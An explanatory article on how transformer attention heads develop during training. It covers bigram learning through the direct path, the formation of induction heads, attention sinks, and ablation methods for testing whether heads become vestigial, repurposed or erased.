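# How Attention Patterns Change During Training, and Whether Models Discard Components They No Longer Need

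## What is an attention pattern, and what would it mean for a model to discard a component?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that contains units called attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head determines how much to draw on each earlier position. The resulting table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them over billions or trillions of words. During training, a head's pattern can sharpen, shift to a new target, spread out almost evenly, or concentrate on the first word of the text. Some heads lose their first pattern after other heads take over their work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations a trained network carries out, want to know what happens to these heads because the answer affects how much they can learn about a finished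 model from its final parameters alone.

### What one head computes

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token at every position. To do this, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer normally contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another.

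In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reverse-engineered transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, and much later work uses their vocabulary. They call the vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. A head takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because the outputs are added together, the heads of one layer act independently, and a researcher can subtract one without changing the other heads in that layer. This makes each head a component, meaning a separable part of the model. A head's output stays in the stream, available to every later layer, unless a later component adds the negative of it.

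Take the text "A green door and then a second green", and suppose that each of its eight words is one token. To compute its output at position 8, the second "green", a head multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix W_Q, which gives a short vector called the query. It multiplies the stream at each of the eight positions by another matrix, W_K, which gives eight keys. Each position then gets a score, the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key:

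s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

Here i is the position that receives information and j is the position that supplies it. The sum stops at i because a language model must not use tokens it has yet to predict. The weights for each i form one row of a triangular table called the attention pattern.

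The attention pattern determines only which positions the head reads from. What it copies depends on two further matrices, W_V and W_O. W_V turns the stream at each position into a value vector, the head averages these vectors using the weights in the row, and W_O turns the average into the vector that the head adds to the stream at position 8. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to read and choosing what to copy are separable, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. Apart from a normalisation step that they ignore, all of the model's nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns. Training can therefore change one part without changing the other, so a head that no longer attends to the right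 position may still have the W_V and W_O needed to copy from it.

### How spread out a pattern is

Attention entropy puts a number on the spread of a row:

H(i) = −(A(i, 1) ln A(i, 1) + … + A(i, i) ln A(i, i))

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the head in the example gives each of the eight positions a weight of 1/8, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, the maximum for eight positions. This pattern is called uniform attention, and it occurs when all the scores are equal. Diffuse attention is a looser term for weights that are spread widely but not exactly equally. If instead one position has a weight of 0.93 and each of the other seven has 0.01, the large weight contributes 0.93 × 0.073, about 0.07, and the small ones contribute 7 × 0.01 × 4.61, about 0.32, so the entropy is about 0.39 nats. A score about 4.5 higher than the other seven is enough to produce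 these weights.

The maximum possible entropy rises with the number of available positions, so an entropy value means little without that number. The first row of any pattern has only one available position, so its entropy is zero whatever the head has learned. There is also no dependable rule for how entropy changes with depth. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states that early layers tend to have lower entropy than later ones, but *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that entropy fell with depth in most of the model types it examined, on a small sample of tasks. The second paper also cautions that low entropy does not identify what a head attends to or imply better performance.

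In the eight-word example, the entropy is 0.39 whichever position receives the 0.93, but that position is what distinguishes most of the named kinds of head. A previous-token head puts the 0.93 on position 7, "second", because it attends to the token just before the current one. A duplicate-token head puts it on position 2, the earlier "green", because it attends to a previous occurrence of the current token. An induction head puts it on position 3, "door", because it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This lets the model predict "door" again, but a previous-token head in an earlier layer must first have recorded at position 3 that "green" came before. If the 0.93 is on position 1, the head is attending to an attention sink, a position, usually the first token, on which heads place most of their attention whatever the text contains.

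Another kind, the multigram head, has no fixed target. It helps predict common sequences of three or more tokens, possibly with gaps. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the skip-trigram "keep … in mind", in which an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in".

An induction head and a head that attends mostly to a sink token can thus have the same entropy but very different effects. The induction head adds information that changes the prediction. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens have markedly smaller value vectors than other tokens, so a head that puts 93% of its weight on one adds very little. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this as a way for a head to do nothing. The weights in each row must sum to one, and placing them on a token with a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output.

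Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, measured such a mismatch in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On one task, two first-layer heads had the same entropy, 0.22 on a scale where 1 is uniform. Removing one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head at any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. This workshop paper used two synthetic datasets, but one counterexample is enough to show that a sharp pattern can be useless.

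### Switching a component off

Researchers therefore switch a head off, which is called ablation, and measure how much worse the model performs. The result depends a good deal on how they switch the head off.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into that average and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers depend on the 100, so zeroing the head may wreck the model, even though the head computes nothing from the text. Mean ablation would leave the head's output unchanged. In the paper's own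 small transformer, mean ablation of the first-layer heads raised the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Although the error doubled, the paper's conclusion that these heads hardly respond to their input seems fair.

Experimenters must also choose whether removing a head can change the attention patterns of later heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes full ablation, which lets those patterns change, from pattern-preserving ablation, in which the experimenter records all patterns in a normal run and reuses them in the run without the head. Pattern-preserving ablation keeps the head's effect on where later heads attend, so it could understate the importance of a previous-token head, whose main contribution to an induction head is helping it find the right position. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results with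 both methods, so this problem does not always arise.

A small effect can also mean that other heads compensate for the ablated one. In the small transformer of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the strongest induction head could solve the task alone with 98% accuracy, but the weaker induction heads together also reached about 98% without it. Ablating only the strongest head would have made it seem to do nothing. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, describes the opposite error, which is to conclude that a neuron handles French because switching it off ruins the model's French. The neuron may instead interact strongly with everything else. Ablating heads in groups helps avoid the first error, and comparing the results with those for random heads from the same layers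 helps avoid the second.

Attention patterns are more informative when compared across training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training, and a few developers publish series of them. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed attention heads through the checkpoints of three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Pythia's series starts from essentially random weights. The earliest public checkpoint comes after 2 billion training tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE, so what their heads did before then cannot be observed.

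Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient (the signal from the model's errors) counteracts the shrinkage. A head that has stopped affecting the predictions receives almost no gradient, so its weights should fade under weight decay, whereas they would stay roughly the same without it. Teaching notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, list weight decay among the forces that come to favour a general solution over a memorised one.

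### "Vestigial organs"

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda described the core of his field as understanding a single finished network. But he said some things might be impossible to explain without watching training, such as "weird vestigial organs", parts that were useful early on and "still stick around" after a later algorithm has superseded them. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether he had seen this in practice. Nanda replied, "I'm not aware of a concrete example," but added that he would be very surprised if it did not happen.

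Someone who reverse-engineers a finished model and finds an attention head with a clear, regular pattern will look for its purpose. If the head stopped serving that purpose after the first few percent of training, they will either find nothing or arrive at a plausible but false explanation.

Saphra made a broader version of this argument the same year in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. Language models at first behave like simple tables of short word sequences and only later show richer linguistic patterns, so parts that form early may have lost their function by the end of training, like the human tailbone. She proposed repeating any analysis of a trained model on several intermediate checkpoints. She also conceded that observation has limits and that causal claims need interventions.

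Within months, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) measured a case of this in image classifiers. It studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture. In the early and middle layers of a standard image network, these neurons became common in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then became less common but did not disappear. Ablating them did more damage early in training than late. Suppressing them from the start harmed learning, but suppressing them from the fifth epoch onward made little difference. The paper calls the remaining class-selective neurons vestigial. The network had no attention heads, so the result did not answer Nanda's question about transformers.

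### Four fates and how to tell them apart

Suppose that other parts of a model have taken over a head's first job. The head is repurposed if it now does other useful work. It is retired if it has dropped its old pattern and ablating it doesn't measurably hurt performance on the task in question. It is a vestige if it still carries out its old computation but no longer helps. A learned function is erased if the weights that implement it have shrunk, or training has overwritten them, so much that nobody can recover it. These categories can overlap, since a retired or repurposed head may or may not have had its old function erased.

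Three measurements separate them.

| Fate | Head's pattern over training | Effect of ablating it over training | Can the old function be recovered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repurposed | Old pattern gives way to a new one | Persists, perhaps on another task | Possibly |
| Retired | Old pattern disappears | Falls to nothing measurable | Possibly |
| Erased | Old pattern disappears | None on the old task | No |
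| Vestige | Old pattern remains | Falls to nothing measurable | Yes, it is still running |

Xu measures the pattern with a selectivity score, which divides the attention a head gives to a target position, such as the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, by a baseline for other positions. The score cannot distinguish a retired head from a repurposed one. Two heads in OLMoE lost much of their induction pattern during training. One became a sink head, and ablating it at the end of training lowered accuracy on an induction test by 0.3 percentage points, no more than ablating random heads would. The other became a duplicate-token head, and ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Each model in the study comes from a single training run, so different heads might well change in these ways in another run.

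Ablation also has to be repeated throughout training, because a test at the end misses heads that mattered only earlier. In a model with 14 million parameters, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found one head whose removal impaired the handling of ambiguous words early in training and another whose removal did so later. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which uses ablation alongside an estimate of model complexity, tracked a multigram head whose ablation scores were well above those of neighbouring heads for much of training and fell to their level only in the last stage. This drop is consistent with the model discarding the head, but it could also mean that other heads had learned to compensate for its removal.

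A finding of "no loss" also holds only for the texts tested. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports that heads learn to use the sink conditionally, so they are inactive on some inputs and active on others. A head that appears inactive on a thousand synthetic sequences may still have a function that those sequences don't require.

Recovery is the hardest of the three to test. A head's attention pattern is separate from what it copies, so an experimenter could impose the pattern from an earlier checkpoint and see whether the value and output matrices still produce the old contribution. The experimenter could also resume training on the old task and compare how long the function takes to return with how long it first took to form. Success in either test would rule out erasure, but failure would be weaker evidence for it, since a different method might have restored the function.

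## Why do models first learn which tokens go together?

An untrained language model assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. Within the first few percent of training, its predictions come to resemble a table of which token usually follows which. Attention to particular tokens develops more slowly, and induction heads form later still. Later components might replace the early table-like solution, so it helps to know what that solution consists of and where the model stores it.

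### Two kinds of link between tokens

A transformer can link a pair of tokens in two different places, which are easy to confuse.

One route for learning which tokens go together is the direct path. The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into a vector in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has only these two matrices and no layers. The product of these matrices is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each next token. Such a model can't move information between positions, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, which measure how often one token follows another. Every larger transformer also contains this product, which often stores pairs that no grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama", without using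 attention.

The other place is a head's query and key matrices. In the first layer, W_Q, W_K and the embedding multiply to give another table, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible earlier token. Each entry is the score the head gives that earlier token based on which two tokens they are, regardless of position. This is token-pair attention. It predicts nothing by itself, and forms a skip-trigram only when combined with what the head copies through W_V and W_O.

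For example, "Ralph" with a space before it is usually a single token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and then raise the logit of "alph". The attention table links "R" to "Ralph", and the copying table links "Ralph" to "alph".

Keeping these tables separate causes errors. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the copying step doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at".

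MLPs and heads that attend to the current token can both contribute to bigram-like predictions, so these predictions alone don't show that the direct path produces them. Elhage and colleagues expect the direct path in larger models to hold only the bigram statistics that other components don't supply.

### Why the direct path learns first

Let T(a, b) be the direct path's logit for token b when the current token is a. Let p(a) be the frequency of a in the data, P(b|a) the frequency with which b follows it, and q(b|a) the probability that the model gives to b. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln q for the tokens that actually come next:

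L = −Σ_a p(a) Σ_b P(b|a) ln q(b|a)

At the start of training the weights are small, so attention is nearly uniform and each head adds little to the stream. The predictions depend almost entirely on T, and differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂T(a, b) = p(a) (q(b|a) − P(b|a))

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c. Token a makes up half the text, and the token after it is b 80% of the time and a or c 10% of the time each. The untrained model assigns all three a probability of 1/3. After token a, the gradient for the logit of b is 0.5 × (0.333 − 0.8) = −0.233, and for the logits of a and c it is 0.5 × (0.333 − 0.1) = +0.117. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the logit of b by 0.233 and lowers the other two by 0.117. The probability of b rises from 0.333 to 0.415, and its gradient shrinks to −0.192. The gradient keeps shrinking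 until the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a made up only 0.5% of the text, the first gradient would be a hundred times smaller, so a model learns what follows common tokens sooner than what follows rare ones.

Nothing in this calculation requires a head to attend to the right place. Compare the gradient on an attention score s(i, j):

∂L/∂s(i, j) = A(i, j) (g · o(j) − g · ō)

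Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at position i, o(j) is what the head would add if it read only from position j, and ō is what it adds now, averaged over all positions. If copying from j would lower the loss more than the current average does, the bracket is negative and training raises the score. But while W_V and W_O are small, every o(j) is close to zero, so the gradient with respect to the score is too.

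The gradient also passes through W_K on its way from the score to W_Q. To compare gradient sizes roughly, we can treat each matrix as a single number, 0.1. The gradient on the unembedding then contains one factor of 0.1, from the embedding. The gradient on W_Q contains four, from W_K, W_V, W_O and the unembedding, which multiply to 0.0001, and its own embedding factors make it smaller still.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem about attention-only transformers trained on natural text. They expanded the gradients early in training and kept only the leading terms, the parts that dominate while the weights are small. Each set of weights is then approximately a statistic of the text multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of steps s and the learning rate η. For more than a handful of steps, the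 factors are roughly these:

| Weights | Factor | Statistic of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output matrix (unembedding) | sη | Which token follows which |
| Value matrix | s²η²/2 | Which tokens appear anywhere earlier, combined with the bigram statistic |
| Query-key matrix | s⁴η⁴/8 | How well an earlier token predicts what follows the current one |

When sη reaches 0.02, the factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. The three statistics differ in size, so these factors are not the sizes of the weights, but the order is clear. The bigram entry for a followed by b is p(a)(P(b|a) − 1/|V|), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This is the negative of the gradient derived above, with q set to a uniform guess. In the three-token example, the entry is 0.233.

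Uniform attention explains the middle row. A head that averages all earlier tokens can still learn what kind of context it is in. In children's stories, for example, "pond", "lake" and "water" tend to come before "fish". Attending to some tokens more than others helps only after the value and output matrices carry this kind of information.

To test the theorem, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the learned matrices with the predicted ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. At ten times that rate, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess, to 5.35. The long agreement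 is an experimental finding that the theorem does not guarantee, because its conditions hold for only about five steps in a model of this size at the lower rate.

The theorem also simplifies ordinary training by assuming plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, no MLPs, and one merged query-key matrix. Real models keep W_Q and W_K separate, which adds another small factor and should delay attention further. But developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient doesn't necessarily mean a tiny step. For real models, the argument that attention develops later because its gradients start smaller is therefore weaker than the argument that a head gains nothing by choosing a position until it can copy something useful from it.

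### Bigrams and then common sequences in a small model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this early learning in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their language model has two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on around 5 billion tokens from a subset of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps.

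Instead of deciding in advance which abilities to look for, they divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex a model is at its current weights. Take weights at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. The volume of this region shrinks as ε does, and, apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks as

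V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. A weight that affects the loss quadratically thus contributes 1/2, and an unused weight contributes nothing. Other weights contribute an amount in between. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ depends on both weights but is so flat near its minimum that λ is only 1/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights in use, with weights that barely affect the loss counting for less.

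Nobody can measure this volume directly in three million dimensions, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC (λ) instead. They started 20 random walks from each checkpoint, with a force pulling the walks back towards the start, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. A larger rise means a higher LLC. The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is rarely at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and Hoogland and colleagues describe why as an open problem.

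They divided training into five stages, LM1 to LM5, using plateaus in the smoothed LLC curve as boundaries. The exact boundaries depend on how much the curve is smoothed and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau, but the first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds.

LM1 covers steps 0 to 900, less than 2% of training. A bigram score measures how closely the model's predictions match the bigram frequencies in the training data, using the cross-entropy between them. The score cannot fall below the entropy of those frequencies. It reached its lowest value, 0.3 nats above this floor, around the end of LM1, which means that the model typically gave a continuation about three-quarters of the probability that a perfect bigram table would. Limited capacity may explain part of the gap, since a full table for the model's 5,000 tokens would have 25 million entries,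 several times the number of parameters in the model.

The model also made no noticeable use of position during LM1, since setting the positional embedding to zero barely changed the loss until step 900. In this architecture the positional embedding enters only the queries and keys, so the test leaves the direct path intact and shows that heads were not yet attending by position. There may still have been some early token-pair attention, which doesn't need position, but the low bigram score makes a large contribution from it unlikely.

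In LM2 (steps 900 to 6,500), the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. To check that it wasn't just getting better at using context in general, Hoogland and colleagues compared its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model's predictions improved inside words that its small vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "L-in-ux" and "P-y-th-on". To predict these sequences, the model must know what came just before the current token, and the positional embedding began to matter at the same time. Some first-layer heads also began to attend more to the previous token, before the model assembled its induction heads in LM3 and LM4.

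A one-layer version trained the same way shifted from bigrams to longer sequences at the same checkpoint, step 900, so the change doesn't depend on a second layer. But in that model, step 900 was the second LLC boundary, after an unexplained dip in the LLC that began at step 400. A plateau in the LLC therefore shows that something changed, but other measurements are needed to identify the change.

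The bigram stage may be clear partly because the vocabulary is small. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, since each bigram is rarer in a larger vocabulary. The factor p(a) in the gradient also supports this explanation. With ten times as many tokens, the model would learn the bigram table more slowly and less evenly, and it could start learning longer sequences before the table was complete.

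### The same order in models without attention

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for this progression in over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how closely the log-probability a model gave a word matched that of an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it. The test sentences were not in any model's training data.

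For every kind of model, the correlation between predictions and single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams and then longer n-grams in order, up to n = 5. As predictions matched longer sequences better, they matched shorter ones worse, especially in the larger models. Predictions therefore approach the bigram table and then move away from it. The model may still contain the table, because later components may add to the direct path's logits without changing them.

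Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a state-space model called Mamba and a recurrent network called RWKV on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Mamba and RWKV don't have transformer-style attention, so the slow start of query and key weights can't be the only reason models learn in this order.

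The bigram gradient gives a more general explanation, because the derivation also applies to Mamba and RWKV, which have an embedding and an unembedding too. Models learn token frequency first because a change to b's logit that applies after every token sums the gradients from all the rows of the table, and that sum isn't scaled down by a small p(a). For a longer sequence, the frequency of the whole context replaces p(a), and a two-token context can't be more common than its last token alone. Rarer contexts give smaller gradients, so models should learn them later whatever mechanism they use. Slow query and key weights would then explain how a transformer moves through these stages, and in particular why it can reach the bigram stage while its heads still attend almost uniformly.

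Michaelov and colleagues also found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. The three measures overlap, and the finding describes only the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show that the models contain a separate mechanism for each.

### From uniform attention to particular tokens

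*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives what a head does after it leaves uniform attention in a one-layer, single-head transformer. In this model, the attention score for an earlier token depends only on that token and the current one, so the theory covers only token-pair attention.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of context token. A common token appears before many different next tokens, while a distinct token appears before only one. Suppose the current token is "the" and the next is either "fish" or "bread". "Was" appears before both, but "water" and "pond" appear only before "fish". At first, the model attends equally to all the context tokens. Attending to "was" doesn't help it predict which token comes next, so the attention score of "was" falls during training, and the scores of "water" and "pond" rise.

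The head then scans, dropping the rarest distinct tokens first and keeping those that most often accompany the current token. If "water" makes up 20% of the context and "pond" 10%, uniform attention gives "water" twice as much total weight. In the theory, the square of this ratio, minus one, grows in proportion to exp(2Δ), where Δ is the rise in the score for "water". This quantity starts at 2² − 1 = 3 and reaches about 22 when the score has risen by 1, at which point "water" gets 4.8 times as much attention as "pond".

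Snapping happens once the output weights have learned to predict the next token well. They then pass back less and less gradient, so the attention scores change very slowly and the pattern looks frozen before any one token has taken all the attention. With K possible next tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and an output learning rate of η, this transition comes at around 2K ln(M)/η steps, which is 276 steps for K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5.

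In experiments with small artificial datasets, attention became concentrated, and raising the output learning rate made it settle sooner and stay more spread out, as the theory predicts. Tian and colleagues also used plain stochastic gradient descent to train one-layer and three-layer models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. In both models, the first layer's attention narrowed and then stopped changing. When they switched to Adam on the artificial data, the learning rate affected which distinct tokens the head chose, but they didn't explain why.

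The theory assumes that the text is very long, that the model has no positional encoding, and that the output weights learn much faster than attention. The growth rates that Im and colleagues derived make the last assumption look reasonable, although Tian and colleagues impose it through the learning rates, and real models normally use one rate for both. A more serious gap is that the main analysis has no residual connection, and so no direct path to supply the bigram statistics. The theory also covers only one layer, so it cannot describe what happens when other layers keep changing a head's input. The two heads in Xu's study that lost much of their induction pattern had not frozen permanently.

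In *JoMA*, a follow-up by much the same team, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about how attention ends up. They added the residual connection and an MLP that trains together with the attention. Under simplified forms of attention, they found that the scores are tied to the MLP's weights throughout training. With exponential attention, which leaves out the softmax's normalisation, and all weights starting from zero, a token's score equals half the sum of the squares of the MLP weights applied to that token. The head therefore attends more to tokens with larger MLP weights, whether positive or negative.

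If the MLP is linear, the weight for the strongest token grows without limit while the others level off, so attention becomes ever sparser. With a nonlinear MLP, each weight approaches a finite target. The weights for tokens that often occur with the current one have larger targets and reach them sooner, so attention is sparse at first. Then the weights for tokens that occur with it less often approach their targets too, and attention spreads out again. The difference in speed is moderate. In the simplified equations, the fastest weight approaches its target at most about 1.65 times as fast as the slowest.

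Real MLPs are nonlinear, so the second theory is the better guide to what happens after the first narrowing. According to its abstract, the theory agrees with results from models trained on WikiText and from the pretrained models OPT and Pythia. However, it assumes that the gradient statistics passed back from later layers are constant, which is only approximately true when all the layers train together. Its result for ordinary softmax attention also assumes that the average attention stays fixed.

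Im and colleagues measured how long the early associations last in Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model with MLPs and many heads per layer. They fed it one token at a time, averaged the query-key products of the heads in each layer, and compared the resulting token-to-token correlations with the ones they had predicted. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer except the first. The agreement then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers. They computed their predictions from OpenWebText, but Pythia learned from the Pile, so the shared pattern must reflect English text in general more than the details of one dataset.

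In Im and colleagues' theory, all layers start from the same associations, so heads must diverge from one another later. They examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 were slow to learn the predicted associations. The heads in layer 13 diverged from one another fastest, which suggests that specialisation begins in the middle of the network.

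## How do specialised attention patterns replace the simple ones?

A table of common pairs and sequences can't predict a pairing that occurs only in the text at hand. If a story introduces a ship called the Plover, a model that relies on such a table will predict the name no better the fifth time than the first. An induction head makes this prediction possible by finding where the current word appeared earlier in the text and what followed it. Much of what researchers know about how specialised heads form comes from studying induction heads.

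### The induction circuit on a short phrase

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The induction circuit needs a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later layer. In the earlier example, "A green door and then a second green", the model is about to predict what follows the "green" at position 8.

The previous-token head copies the previous token into the residual stream at every position. At position 3, for example, the residual stream already holds "door", and the head adds "green" from position 2.

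The induction head's query at position 8 comes from the current token, "green". Its W_K reads the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 3 means roughly "preceded by green". The query matches this key, so position 3 gets a high attention score. W_V and W_O then copy the token there, which raises the logit of "door". A head in a one-layer model can't make this match, because its key at position 3 depends only on the token "door" and the position.

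Suppose the match puts 93% of the head's attention on position 3, and the head would raise a token's logit by 5 if it attended only to that token. The logit of "door" then rises by 4.65, which multiplies its odds by about 105. If the bigram table gave "door" a probability of 0.1% after "green", the probability is now about 9.5%. The head only adds to the direct path's logits, so it can override the bigram table without erasing it.

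An induction head's computation works for any pair of tokens, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised pairs don't help. The paper found that heads that pass this test also seem to complete looser patterns, in which the earlier text only resembles the current text.

### A sudden improvement early in training

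The same paper gave the first detailed account of how induction heads form. It followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appeared abruptly and early in models of every size with more than one layer. During the same period, the training loss had a visible bump and the models acquired most of their in-context learning ability.

In-context learning here means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. The paper measures it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. If these losses are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context.

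Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning might have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. When they changed the architecture in a way that affected whether and when induction heads could form, the improvement shifted to match. When they ablated induction heads in small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply.

The strength of the evidence depends on the model. For small attention-only models, the paper claims strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, it claims strong causal evidence only that they account for some of it, and rates its causal evidence that they account for most of it as medium. For large models, the evidence that they account for most of it is correlational, and the paper acknowledges that something else might explain the correlation.

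*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt that credits function vector heads, rather than induction heads, with few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The claims about the two kinds of head may both be right, since a falling loss over 500 tokens of ordinary text and success at a task with examples are different measures.

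### What predicts when induction heads appear

Earlier estimates of when induction heads form ranged from 64 million training tokens to 3 billion. Aoyama and colleagues explain much of this range by how many tokens the model processes in each update of its weights. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters, varying the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per text), and added pretrained Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads appeared was approximately

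U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, induction heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 texts of the same length, they should form after about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore mean fewer updates but more tokens before induction heads form. Model size was not a significant predictor of when they form.

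The formula was fitted to measurements rather than derived. Its predictions correlated with the observed token counts at 0.986, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy, because both predicted and observed counts include B and C as factors. More reassuringly, the timing varied little across three random seeds in the six configurations where Aoyama and colleagues checked this.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. With a batch size of 16, models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them. Short contexts contain few repeated bigrams. When Aoyama and colleagues changed the amount of repetition while keeping the batch and context size fixed, the induction heads became stronger or weaker but did not appear significantly earlier or later.

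To find out what kind of repetition matters, they generated text from real bigram statistics and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, such as a second "green" after "green door" has appeared. Reliability is the probability that the same continuation, "door", follows again. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed unless reliability was 0.2 or lower. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. Completed repeats make up 9% of tokens whether frequency is 0.1 and reliability 0.9 or the other way round, but induction heads form only when reliability is 0.9. This makes sense because copying a continuation that is usually wrong rarely lowers the loss.

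### The heads connect before their patterns change

In the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, the model first learned bigrams and common sequences, then formed the induction circuit during stages LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500) and LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000). Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token throughout both stages. Two second-layer heads developed the induction pattern in LM4, as in-context learning improved.

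This is much later than the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts. The model saw about 100,000 tokens per step, for which the formula gives between 1,200 and 1,700 updates at context sizes from 512 to 2,048. But the model had no MLPs and a vocabulary a tenth as large, and the formula has no term for the learning rate. Its constant probably holds only for models trained in similar ways.

The heads had begun to connect before either of these stages. Hoogland and colleagues measured composition, which is how strongly a later head reads from the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. The future previous-token and induction heads started to compose during LM2, between steps 900 and 6,500, before induction was measurable in the model's predictions or attention patterns. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would therefore date the circuit thousands of steps too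 late.

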